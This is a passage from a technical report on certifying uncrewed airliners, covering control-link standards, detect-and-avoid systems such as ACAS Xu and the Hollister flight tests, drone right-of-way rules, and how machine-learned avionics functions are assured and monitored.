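Volume VI of Annex 10 is mostly an outline. It limits the link to what the flight needs and gives priority to flight-control messages, then urgent collision-avoidance messages, then air traffic control. It requires the link to perform well enough for safe operation but gives no figures. The chapters on commercial satellites, on dedicated aviation satellites and ground stations, and on networks that aircraft form among themselves each contain only the words "To be developed".

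American standards go further. RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023) runs to more than 1,000 pages and provides input to the safety analysis under section 25.1309. It sets no design assurance levels, because the right level depends on how automated the aircraft is, how many links it has and how many people live below. It also leaves out transoceanic flights, where a long-haul airliner would depend most on satellites. The FAA's draft order on link radios, *TSO-C213a* (2022), covers only the radio layer of a ground-based link, so the applicant has to get the rest of the link approved when installing the radio in a particular aircraft.

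A link also needs frequencies on which other users are not allowed to interfere. ICAO's list for ground-based links includes 5,030 to 5,091 megahertz, a band allocated to aviation safety. Satellite links may use several aviation safety bands and, under certain conditions, ordinary commercial satellite bands. When many aircraft share a band, a system is needed to manage it, and RTCA expects to publish a standard in June 2027 for managing the 5,030 megahertz band in the United States. Warwick reports in *UAS C2 Link Standard Anticipates BVLOS Rollout* that RTCA has also issued a standard for radios outside the aviation bands, using frequencies around 450 megahertz that one American company holds under licence. RTCA is working on another for mobile-phone networks. ICAO's list includes neither the 450 megahertz frequencies nor mobile-phone networks, so for now they look more useful for domestic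 flights.

In April 2026 Diotalevi, the controllers' representative on ICAO's drone panel, reported that the panel had approved its last package of standards but that values for link performance were still to come. ICAO has agreed to publish initial values for particular situations, especially over the high seas. The panel is first checking whether the distances that controllers already keep between aircraft leave room for the link's delay. Diotalevi sees a real possibility that remotely piloted aircraft will need larger distances, particularly around airports. Diotalevi would call that a "major defeat", because the panel had always assumed that controllers could treat these aircraft like any others.

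A rough calculation suggests that a lost link is a bigger difficulty than the ordinary delay. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 250 knots each close at about 257 metres per second. Near airports, controllers typically keep aircraft at least three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) apart. Half a second of delay uses up about 130 metres of that, but a lost-link timer of 15 seconds, during which the aircraft may not respond to instructions, would use up 3.9 kilometres. A shorter timer would save distance but cause more lost links. Keeping aircraft farther apart would be safe, but it would cut the number of aircraft an airport can handle and weaken the case for letting these aircraft in.

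### Jamming and false commands

An attacker can try to block a control link or impersonate the pilot. Encryption and authentication, which lets the aircraft check who sent a command, protect against impersonation. ICAO requires the aircraft to be able to confirm at any time that an authorised station is controlling it. The panel singled out the moments when a link starts, ends or changes path, because an intruder could exploit a new connection. Older military systems were less secure. In 2009 American officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had recorded unencrypted video from US drones, although this gave them no control over the aircraft.

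Encryption does not prevent jamming, which causes a lost link. The aircraft then needs to navigate its stored route, and if it relies on satellite navigation, the same jammer may block that too. The design therefore needs a way to navigate without external radio signals. Because an attacker can cause a lost link at will, the assumption of one lost link per 1,000 hours no longer applies, and the automation has to succeed every time.

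### Taking over a hijacked airliner

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, remote control looked like a way to save airliners. Later that month President George W. Bush spoke of research into technology that would let controllers land a distressed aeroplane from the ground. In November 2006 Boeing received a US patent, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle*, for an autopilot that nobody on board could switch off or cut power to. The crew could activate it with a switch, or it could activate on a signal from the ground or when sensors detected an attempt to force the cockpit door. It would then fly a stored route, or one sent from the ground, and land. No airliner in service is known to carry such a system.

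It would have defeated the method used on 11 September, in which hijackers killed or removed the pilots and flew the aeroplanes themselves. It might also stop a murderous pilot. In the Germanwings crash, and in a similar one in Namibia in 2013 that killed 33 people, the colleague locked outside hammered on the cockpit door, and the sensors in Boeing's patent could have detected the hammering and responded. It would not protect against a bomb, and hijackers could still threaten the passengers to make the people on the ground give in.

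The new danger is that the system might take over when it should not. Part 25 requires a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot, and crews have needed to switch off other automatic systems too. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the crash did so by switching off the motor that MCAS was driving. Crews also deal with electrical fires by cutting power to suspect equipment, which they could not do with this system. An unwanted takeover that sent the aeroplane the wrong way would be catastrophic, so no single fault could be allowed to cause it. But a crew under attack has only a few seconds, so the trigger has to work with a single press. Requiring two separate actions would let a hijacker block the takeover by preventing either one.

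Airline jets have flown more than a billion hours since 2001. A takeover system that failed at the permitted rate of once in a billion hours would have caused about one crash in that time. Over the same period, no hijacker is known to have seized an airliner's controls and crashed it, probably in part because of reinforced cockpit doors, which need no link. The system could therefore have prevented only the handful of crashes that pilots caused deliberately, and only if it had triggered and worked. Its benefit is about the same size as its permitted risk, even before counting the risk of attacks on the system itself. Unlike a hijacker in a cockpit, someone who broke into the ground system could reach every aeroplane fitted with it.

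A remotely piloted airliner would have no cockpit for hijackers to storm, but an authorised pilot, or an intruder at an authorised console, could still fly it into the ground. Checking that commands come from an authorised station would block outsiders using their own transmitters, but it would not stop either of these people.

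## Avoiding other aircraft without eyes on board

A remote pilot cannot look out of the window for other aircraft, even with a perfect control link. In the United States, section 91.113 of the operating rules requires anyone operating an aircraft to see and avoid others whenever the weather allows, even on flights that air traffic control is directing. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it. The eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* gives no distance for "well clear", so pilots judge it by eye.

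The section does not say that the person has to be on board, but a camera in the nose has several limitations. A high-definition camera that covers 90 degrees has only about 21 pixels per degree. At four kilometres, a light aeroplane with an 11-metre wingspan would be three pixels wide, and at a closing speed of 300 knots it would arrive in 26 seconds. A single camera's picture also shows direction but not distance, reaches the pilot after a delay and disappears if the link drops.

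Software could search the pictures from several cameras for other aircraft. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, one avionics maker thinks cameras can beat a human observer at finding aircraft that are hard to see. But the manufacturer would have to prove how far away the software finds aircraft and how often it misses one.

### Controllers, pilots and the last few seconds

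Air traffic controllers keep aircraft on instrument flight plans apart from one another. In much of the airspace, they do not separate those aircraft from light aircraft flying visually, whose pilots may not be talking to a controller. Pilots stay well clear of this visual traffic by making a small turn or change of height early. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, gives remote pilots both early alerts and last-second instructions. According to GlobalSpec's summary of the European standard for ACAS Xu, a remote pilot who receives an early alert agrees the manoeuvre with the controller, or decides alone if not in contact with one.

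Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS as a last resort. When two aircraft are seconds from colliding, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. In July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, because one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had instructed them to climb. International rules now direct crews to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

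### Well clear in numbers

Because software cannot judge "well clear" by eye, RTCA's standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, defines it using three measurements. An aircraft has lost well clear when all three are within their limits at the same time.

| Measurement | En route | Near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in height | 450 feet or less | 450 feet or less |
| Predicted miss distance | 4,000 feet or less | 1,500 feet or less |
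| Time left (modified tau) | 35 seconds or less | 0 seconds |

The predicted miss distance is how far apart the aircraft would pass, measured horizontally, if both kept flying straight. The time left comes from a formula in which *r* is the horizontal distance between them, *v* the closing speed and *D* the miss distance in the table:

time = (*r*² − *D*²) ÷ (*r* × *v*)

The time counts as zero once the aircraft are closer than *D*. Otherwise, when two aircraft drift together slowly on nearly parallel paths, dividing distance by closing speed could still give several minutes when they were almost touching.

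According to GlobalSpec, some members of the committee that wrote DO-365 questioned whether equipment without an explicit collision-avoidance function would be safe enough compared with a pilot's eyes, and whether the definition was usable. The committee also had no formal safety analysis to work from, so the FAA set up a panel to study the risks. Still, a manufacturer can test a system against the definition. Older large drones had nothing comparable, and Germany's Euro Hawk never had an approved system for avoiding traffic.

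### How the system finds traffic and chooses a manoeuvre

Aircraft with ADS-B Out are the easiest to detect, because this equipment broadcasts their satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second. Many others have a transponder, which replies to radio queries. The delay before the reply gives the distance and the message gives the height, but finding the direction requires a special antenna. Radar also detects aircraft that transmit nothing. Software merges these signals into one track for each aircraft, weighting them differently because a broadcast position may be wrong or fake. ACAS Xr, the related system for rotorcraft, ranks a plain transponder reply above a broadcast that no other sensor has confirmed.

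TCAS follows fixed rules about the time left before the closest approach, whereas ACAS Xu uses a table calculated in advance. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table gives the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre, including doing nothing. The developers set a very high penalty for a near-collision and a low one for an unnecessary alert or a change of instruction. In flight, the system allows for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is and what it will do next, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest average penalty. It can order turns as well as climbs and descents, which helps drones that climb slowly.

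Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert a penalty of 5. If the risk of a near-collision is 2% when staying on course and 0.1% when climbing, the expected penalty is 20 points for staying and 6 for climbing, including the alert, so the system orders a climb. If the risk of staying is only 0.3%, the expected penalty for staying is 3 points and the system issues no alert. The real table also accounts for the option to wait a second and decide again.

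### One encounter, second by second

If a remotely piloted cargo aeroplane flying at 180 knots meets a light aeroplane head-on at the same height, flying at 120 knots, they close at 300 knots, or one nautical mile every 12 seconds. DO-365 calls for a first alert about 55 seconds before the loss of well clear, on average, and an urgent one about 25 seconds before.

| Time to collision | Distance apart | Event |
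|---|---|---|
| 92 seconds | 7.7 nautical miles | First alert |
| 62 seconds | 5.2 nautical miles | Urgent alert |
| 37 seconds | 3.1 nautical miles | Loss of well clear |
| 25 seconds | 2.1 nautical miles | Typical time for a collision-avoidance order |

If the pilot takes 30 seconds to study the display, call the controller and enter a new heading, the aeroplane starts turning 62 seconds before the predicted collision. A 30-degree right turn, which takes about 10 seconds, makes the two aircraft miss each other by nearly 9,000 feet. Half a second of link delay would make little difference in this case.

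Delay matters much more if nobody acts until the collision-avoidance order is issued. An aeroplane that starts to climb within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute will be about 460 feet higher when the two aircraft pass. If it takes 15 seconds to respond, it will be only about 210 feet higher. An automatic response is therefore much safer than sending the order to the ground and waiting for a pilot to carry it out. Some Airbus airliners already let the autopilot follow TCAS orders while the crew supervises.

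### Flight tests at Hollister

Under an FAA contract, Reliable Robotics, a California company that automates the single-engine Cessna Caravan cargo aeroplane, tested a complete system for avoiding other aircraft in August 2025. Its Caravan flew instrument approaches at Hollister Municipal Airport with a safety pilot aboard and a remote pilot in Mountain View. A radio link sent ground radar tracks to the aircraft, where a prototype processor combined them with transponder signals and ran ACAS Xr.

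A crewed Cessna 182 flew planned conflicts with the Caravan, and a small drone replaced it as the intruder on one day. Over eight days the team flew 56 encounters, of which 14 were en route, 18 at the edge of the airport zone and 24 inside it. The aircraft met on head-on, crossing, overtaking and converging paths, among others. The planners kept the crewed aircraft at least 2,500 feet apart. The avoidance system was not connected to the flight controls, and the remote pilot did not follow its advice but recorded after each encounter whether the advice had been good.

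The remote pilot flew 36 of the encounters and thought an alert was necessary in 31. The system gave appropriate guidance in 21 of those, or 68%. It gave no guidance in four and responded too late in eight. In one encounter, its guidance would have taken the Caravan towards high ground.

The company suspects that the transponder signals caused much of the trouble. In most encounters they placed the Cessna thousands of feet from its true position, and they usually gave no direction, so the pilot's map could not show the plane. The same software had given timely advice in ground simulations with accurate tracks. But an aircraft in service would depend on its sensors too, and in these flights the radar also lost tracks for no clear reason and the link sometimes dropped out for seconds at a time.

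In a press release, Reliable Robotics (2026) presented as a key finding that ACAS X behaved differently en route and near airports. ACAS X is meant to do this, but according to the company's technical report, the prototype did not follow the airport rules. Its maker had not programmed it to apply them to transponder-only tracks, and a track without a direction cannot be used to tell whether the other aircraft is inside the airport zone. The problem did not appear in simulations because they used other kinds of track. The tests therefore show why the switch to airport rules matters, but they do not show that it works.

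### Silent aircraft, busy airports and lost links

American rules do not require every aircraft to broadcast its position. GAO lists gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters among the exceptions, and the FAA can let military and police flights switch their broadcasts off. For aircraft without a transponder, DO-365 uses a smaller zone of 2,200 feet with no time limit, because sensors detect them later. In the head-on encounter above, a pilot who needs 30 seconds to respond could stay 2,200 feet away only if the sensors detected the other aircraft about four nautical miles away. An aircraft that started turning by itself within two seconds would need a detection range of less than two nautical miles.

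Even those ranges are not easy to achieve. At Hollister, the small drone carried a reflector that should have made it look as large to the radar as a light aeroplane, but the radar never detected it from about six nautical miles away.

Near an airport, normal traffic passes close by. A light aeroplane preparing to land may fly parallel to the runway, half a nautical mile (about 3,000 feet) to one side, in the opposite direction to an aircraft on final approach. The en route limit of 4,000 feet would trigger an alert almost every time this happened, and pilots would learn to ignore the alerts. The 1,500-foot limit avoids these alerts but leaves less time to react.

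The remaining protection also weakens near the ground. In January 2025 an army helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land in Washington, and 67 people died. The helicopter's crew had told the controller they could see the jet, and the helicopter was not broadcasting its position. The jet's TCAS warned of traffic, but it does not give instructions to climb or descend at such a low height. See-and-avoid failed with trained pilots in both cockpits, so matching human eyes would be a low standard for a new system.

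If the control link fails, an aircraft on its stored route has to avoid traffic without help. It can still receive transponder signals and broadcasts, but with the Hollister arrangement it would lose the radar tracks, which also travel by radio from the ground. A single outage could cut off both the pilot and the only means of detecting aircraft that transmit nothing, which is a common-cause failure. An airliner would need its own radar or cameras, and its avoidance system would need authority over the flight controls. A false alarm could then steer the aircraft into danger with nobody able to overrule it. The manufacturer would have to develop the system to the same standard as the flight controls, and the system would need reliable terrain data to prevent bad advice like that at Hollister.

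### Who gives way to a drone?

Small drones in the United States currently have to give way to all other aircraft and stay in sight of their operators unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, mostly at low altitude. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the most disputed part. A drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft

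- is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device,
- is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C),
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- is over one of the most densely populated areas.

The requirement for drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position would apply only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA had considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B Out but rejected this because of the cost.

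Drone operators told GAO that ADS-B is more effective than cameras, microphones or radar, and that extra sensors add weight, which affects safety. Most of the more than 1,000 waivers the FAA had approved by December 2025 relied on ADS-B. Some commenters on the proposal said the technology for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position is too expensive and its value is unproven. Many wanted position broadcasts to be mandatory at low altitude, possibly through cheap portable devices.

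AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 American pilots and aircraft owners, wants drones to detect every aircraft in all airspace. It argues that right-of-way rules have long favoured less manoeuvrable aircraft, whereas many drones can stop and hover. It notes that crop dusters, seaplanes and emergency helicopters fly below 500 feet, and that ADS-B is unreliable at low altitude. AOPA also thinks newcomers should pay for the equipment, and objects to giving an empty drone priority over an aircraft with people aboard.

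AOPA's strongest point is that pilots cannot give way to something they cannot see. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots would have well under a 10% chance of spotting a hobby-sized drone. A drone one metre wide looks about as big from 500 metres as a pea does from four metres. An aeroplane at 110 knots covers that distance in about nine seconds. The FAA has long estimated that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to spot a hazard, recognise it and move out of the way, so the proposed rule would more often settle who was to blame for a collision than prevent one.

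More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way, and the FAA reopened the question for two weeks in early 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since July and had a legal deadline of 7 December.

The rule would not cover airliners, and AOPA expects uncrewed aircraft carrying passengers to follow the existing right-of-way rules and carry advanced detection equipment. The drone operators' arguments about weight and cost are much weaker for an aircraft that already has room for a radar.

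## Software that learns, and aircraft that decide

An avoidance system that steers an airliner away from traffic by itself makes a decision that a pilot used to make. It can do this without machine learning. ACAS Xu, for example, uses a precalculated table, and an engineer can check any entry. Regulators already have a way to approve software like that, however complicated it becomes, but they are still working out how to approve software that has learned its behaviour from examples.

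### Automation without learning

In conventional automation, engineers write down what the system should do and programmers turn that into code. Automatic landing on today's airliners works this way, and so does the stored route a drone follows if it loses its control link. An aircraft could take off, cross an ocean, avoid traffic and land with nobody aboard while following only rules that people had written.

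In machine learning, engineers choose the general form of a program, and a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. The usual form is a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by thousands of these numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers.

Manufacturers mainly want machine learning for tasks that nobody can write explicit rules for, such as recognizing a runway in rain at dusk. The maker of an uncrewed airliner could keep machine learning out of most systems, but would find it hardest to avoid in those that replace a pilot's eyes, for example to spot a glider that transmits no signal.

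The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". Initial approvals will cover only fixed networks. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same input, but nobody can be sure what it will do with a new one.

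### Which DO-178C steps stop working

DO-178C relies on written requirements, links from each requirement to the code, and tests that exercise all of the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain how a neural network undermines each of these.

Engineers can specify exactly when an airliner's ground spoilers must open. For a network that recognises runway signs, they can require a success rate, but the training pictures define what a sign looks like.

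Reviewers cannot link requirements to individual weights in a neural network, and even a small network for avoiding one other aircraft has about 21,000 weights.

Coverage also fails, though less obviously. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and nearly all of it runs on every input, so a test with a single picture can reach 100% coverage without showing how the network will handle any other picture. In the spoiler example, by contrast, the testers could tell from a gap in coverage that they had missed a case.

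Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes Ford, of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, who sees no need to "reinvent assurance" because engineers can verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. That is reasonable for Ford's example, a network that suggests a cruising altitude to a pilot who can ignore it. It is much less convincing for a function that has to work the first time in a situation nobody tested.

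### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Regulators and industry are building a replacement called learning assurance, the evidence that a machine-learned function was built from adequate data and behaves as intended. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W:

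1. Engineers write requirements for the learned function and define its operating domain.
2. They collect, check and label data, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and check it against test data that played no part in the training.
4. They write an exact description of the trained model.
5. Programmers turn the description into software under DO-178C, or into a chip under DO-254.
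6. Testers check on the aircraft's own type of computer that the installed model still behaves like the trained one, and then test the whole system.

The operating domain is the full set of conditions in which the function has to work, with limits for each input. For a landing camera it might include light levels, rain, runway types and distance. The data have to be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of that domain, so even a million pictures would not be enough if they all showed dry runways at noon.

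Step 6 matters because companies train models on powerful computers and then run them on small avionics processors, which may round numbers differently. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, limit the difference to the margin by which the trained model meets its requirement. If the requirement allows a worst error of 3% on the test data and the trained model's worst error is 2.4%, the installed model may differ from the trained one by up to 0.6 percentage points on any input and still comply. The strictest option is to make the two models' outputs identical to the last bit.

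The tools that convert a model for the target chip also cause problems. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) rejected the popular compiler TVM for avionics because it transforms the model so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves the output of each stage for inspection.

### Where the guidance stands

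EASA began with general guidance that classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 AI only processes information, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from design assurance levels.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency proposed a third issue. According to EASA (2026), it also covers level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

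Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency wants to leave room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. A September list of EASA's recent work did not include this second proposal (EASA, 2026).

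The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It gives principles rather than detailed certification rules, because the agency prefers to learn from one project at a time. Its first example was the Collins altitude adviser, at design assurance level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance based on the network's operating domain, its training data and test results. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

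Both agencies are involved in a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The committee started in 2019 and first listed the gaps in existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). A draft drew about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That briefing gave June 2026 as the publication date. By April the target had moved to the third quarter, according to EUROCAE's *Broadcast 24* (2026). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and a report on reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

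The FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. This request is practical, at least for modest targets, because a network's error rate, unlike the failure rate of ordinary flight software, is often high enough to measure.

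### The ceiling at level C

The first edition of ED-324 will cover only networks trained before delivery on labelled examples, and only up to design assurance level C. EASA will also refuse learned components at levels A and B for now. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier research and found that conventional development processes had been enough for learned functions only up to level C, in selected uses such as classifying runway signs.

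Level C only covers functions whose failure would be major at worst. Much of what a learned function would do on an airliner without a pilot aboard, such as finding the runway or spotting silent traffic, could be catastrophic if it went wrong. A manufacturer can't currently get such a function approved through the standard route, and the forthcoming standard won't change that.

### From a safety target to an error rate

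A network that recognises signs will miss some, so engineers need to know how many misses are acceptable. Pai (2025) works this out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs.

The pilots are watching for the signs as well, so a failure of the warning is only minor, with a limit of about 1 in 1,000 flight hours. After a fault tree has given other causes their share, the system may miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. It takes 12 pictures as the aeroplane approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Missing a sign therefore takes seven or more failures out of 12. If the network misses any one picture with probability *p*, the chance of missing the sign is

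P = Σ (12 choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12

The chance of missing a sign is 2 in 10,000 when *p*, the network's miss rate on a single picture, is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which lowers that chance to about 1 in 20,000. So a network that misses the sign in one picture in ten can be good enough. A company would need about 26,400 independent test pictures to be 99.9% sure that the measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one.

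This gives engineers a number they can test against, which is an advance on asking for a network that is "accurate enough". But the formula treats the 12 pictures as independent. Pai gives reasons for accepting this, yet all 12 show the same sign in the same light. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every picture. The system would then miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit, however well it did on the others.

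The assumption becomes more dangerous as targets get stricter. According to the formula, a network that missed 2% of pictures would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. That figure is not credible, for the same reason that three copies of a drone's flight computer are not a thousand times safer than one.

### Estimating a helicopter's weight

Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them in flight, so crews add up the weight of the empty aircraft, people, fuel and cargo. The result is deliberately pessimistic. A more accurate figure would improve terrain warnings and estimates of how much life is left in mechanical parts. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), Valot, Mechouche and colleagues trained a neural network on data from Airbus's fleet and took it through the second half of the W-shaped development process, assuming level C.

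The network reads 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, 25 times over about 12 seconds of a take-off. The team required an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight and measured 1.9%. They calculated that the test needed at least 1,811 samples, and they had 2,110.

They also compared the installed model with the trained one on two avionics processors, using several compilers and number formats. Eight of nine configurations matched exactly on every test sample. In the ninth, the compiler merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which changed the rounding. Turning off this merging fixed the mismatch.

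The W-shaped process therefore looks workable for a modest function. However, the error requirement limits only the average, so a few estimates could still be badly wrong. A model that was 1% off on 95 take-offs and 20% off on five would have an average error of 1.95%. The team also required the estimates to explain at least 80% of the variation in weight, which penalises large errors more heavily but does not limit the size of any single error.

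The software rejects an estimate when a measurement falls outside its permitted range. It needs a separate detector for readings that are each normal but form a combination unlike anything in the training data. That detector is a type of learned model that ED-324 doesn't yet cover.

### Safety nets

Sometimes engineers already have a table of the right answers for every input and want a network only to save memory. The full ACAS X tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs about four, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte. A network can imitate the tables in a few megabytes but will get some entries wrong.

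A safety net fixes this by storing the correct answer for each of those entries. Before using the network, the software checks whether the current situation is on the list and, if so, uses the stored answer. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for simplified versions of the two halves of ACAS X, one of which orders turns and the other climbs or descents.

| System | Situations the network gets right | Size of network | Size of stored corrections |
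|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.2 megabytes | 1.5 megabytes |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.4 megabytes | 221 megabytes |

The developers have checked that each network and its corrections together give the right answer at every point in the table, which is much stronger evidence than a test on a sample. A poor network would be just as safe but would need a longer list of corrections.

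But the table covers a grid of situations, and real aircraft fly between the grid points. The software rounds each situation to the nearest point. In the turning system, 41 values cover all directions to the other aircraft, so they are nine degrees apart on average. At a distance of two nautical miles, rounding by half that spacing misplaces the other aircraft by almost 1,000 feet. The original tables blend the values of neighbouring points. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for situations between grid points to future work. In the turning system, their models also fix both aircraft at a single speed. A full version of ACAS Xu would have about 10,000 times as many situations in each part of the table.

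The method doesn't carry over to a camera, because nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible picture.

### A simple monitor over a complex function

Run-time assurance is an attempt to avoid having to prove that a complex function is safe. Engineers let the function fly the aircraft but add a much simpler monitor. The monitor checks a few limits that engineers can verify fully, and if the function is about to break one, it hands control to a simple backup. ASTM International published a standard for this arrangement on drones in 2017. Since 2014, the US Air Force's F-16s have carried a system based on the same idea that pulls the aircraft up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

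Suppose a learned camera system guides an uncrewed airliner to the runway when jamming has knocked out satellite navigation. A monitor checks speed, bank angle, rate of descent and height, and if it detects a problem, a backup system makes the aircraft climb away and try again. Assume that the camera system gives dangerous guidance once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor or backup fails once in every million times it is needed. The risk then depends on how many kinds of dangerous guidance the monitor can recognise.

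| Dangerous guidance the monitor can't recognise | Chance of catastrophe per hour | Against the limit of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 10 times under |
| 1 case in 100,000 | About 1 in a billion | At the limit |
| 1 case in 100 | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times over |

A more reliable monitor would make almost no difference in the last row, because the monitor is already working correctly and has no abnormal reading to detect. For example, the network might identify a taxiway beside the runway as the runway. Speed, bank, descent and height would all be normal until the aeroplane landed on another one. Human crews can make the same mistake. In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco and flew over waiting airliners before it climbed away.

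The monitor could catch this error if it had the aircraft's position. In this example satellite navigation is jammed, so the monitor would need another source, such as the radio beam of an instrument landing system. An aircraft with a source that accurate could usually land without the camera.

Measuring the monitor's coverage is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one case in 100,000, a company would have to test it on about 300,000 examples of dangerous guidance, and the monitor would have to catch every one. The company could generate the examples in a simulator, but only for dangers that somebody had thought of. Tightening the limits would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms, each of which would make the aircraft abandon a landing that was going well.

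Run-time assurance is still the most promising way to use learned functions in serious roles, especially where a few measurable limits define safety, such as a minimum height above the ground. A manufacturer would have to persuade the regulator that the monitor keeps a failure of the learned function from being worse than major. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA won't lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system.

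### AI-written code and machine-checked proofs

AI can also help people write conventional flight software, in which case the aircraft carries no neural network. AI systems can now write large programs and prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. A much smaller program, called a proof checker, verifies every step of the proof.

Formal proofs of software used to take a huge amount of work. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. If AI made such proofs much easier to produce, developers could use them in place of many tests, which the supplement to DO-178C already allows. AI could also draft tests and the links between requirements and code.

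The total saving depends on how much of the cost comes from those tasks. For example, if they made up 60% of a project's cost and AI cut that share by three quarters, the project would still cost 55% as much as before.

Tool qualification is the evidence that a development tool is trustworthy, and it limits which checks a developer can skip. Under the approach EASA set out in September 2026, an AI tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. Otherwise, developers who rely on its output have to qualify it in proportion to the risk. Valot and colleagues skipped some low-level testing because a qualified conventional tool had generated the code. A large AI model would be much harder to qualify because, as with the networks it might help to certify, its behaviour comes from weights that can't be traced to requirements.

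With machine-checked proofs, nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker will reject a wrong one. The checker is small enough to qualify by ordinary means. People still have to trust that the formal specification matches what they intended.

AI could also undermine the independent checking that levels A and B require. If one AI model wrote the specification, the code and the tests, a single misreading of the requirement could appear in all three, and every test would still pass. Having a second copy of the same model review the work wouldn't solve this. A different model might, but separate human teams have often made the same mistakes, and models trained on similar data could too. For now, the safest arrangement is probably for people to write or closely review the specification and let machines do most of the work that follows.

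According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA planned a policy statement in 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose early any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents.

AI could most help a company that wants to reuse drone software that lacks proper records, because it could draft the missing requirements from the code much faster than engineers can. Engineers would still have to compare each requirement with what an airliner needs. Even a perfect proof that the code meets its requirements would not replace that comparison, and such a proof would not have prevented the A320 from overrunning the runway at Warsaw.

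## Why a military approval does not carry over to civil use

Large drones with incomplete records fly every day because armed forces approve their own aircraft. A military airworthiness approval is a defence authority's decision that an aircraft is safe enough for the military's own flights. It can be a permit for a few test flights or a full military type certificate.

### Who accepts the risk

British military certification looks much like civil certification. *RA 5810*, the UK Ministry of Defence regulation on military type certificates, requires a certification basis, a programme for showing compliance and a review by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). It also allows special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. But the applicant is a ministry official, not the manufacturer, and the MAA is part of the ministry, so the same ministry buys, certifies and flies the aircraft and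 is responsible for any crashes.

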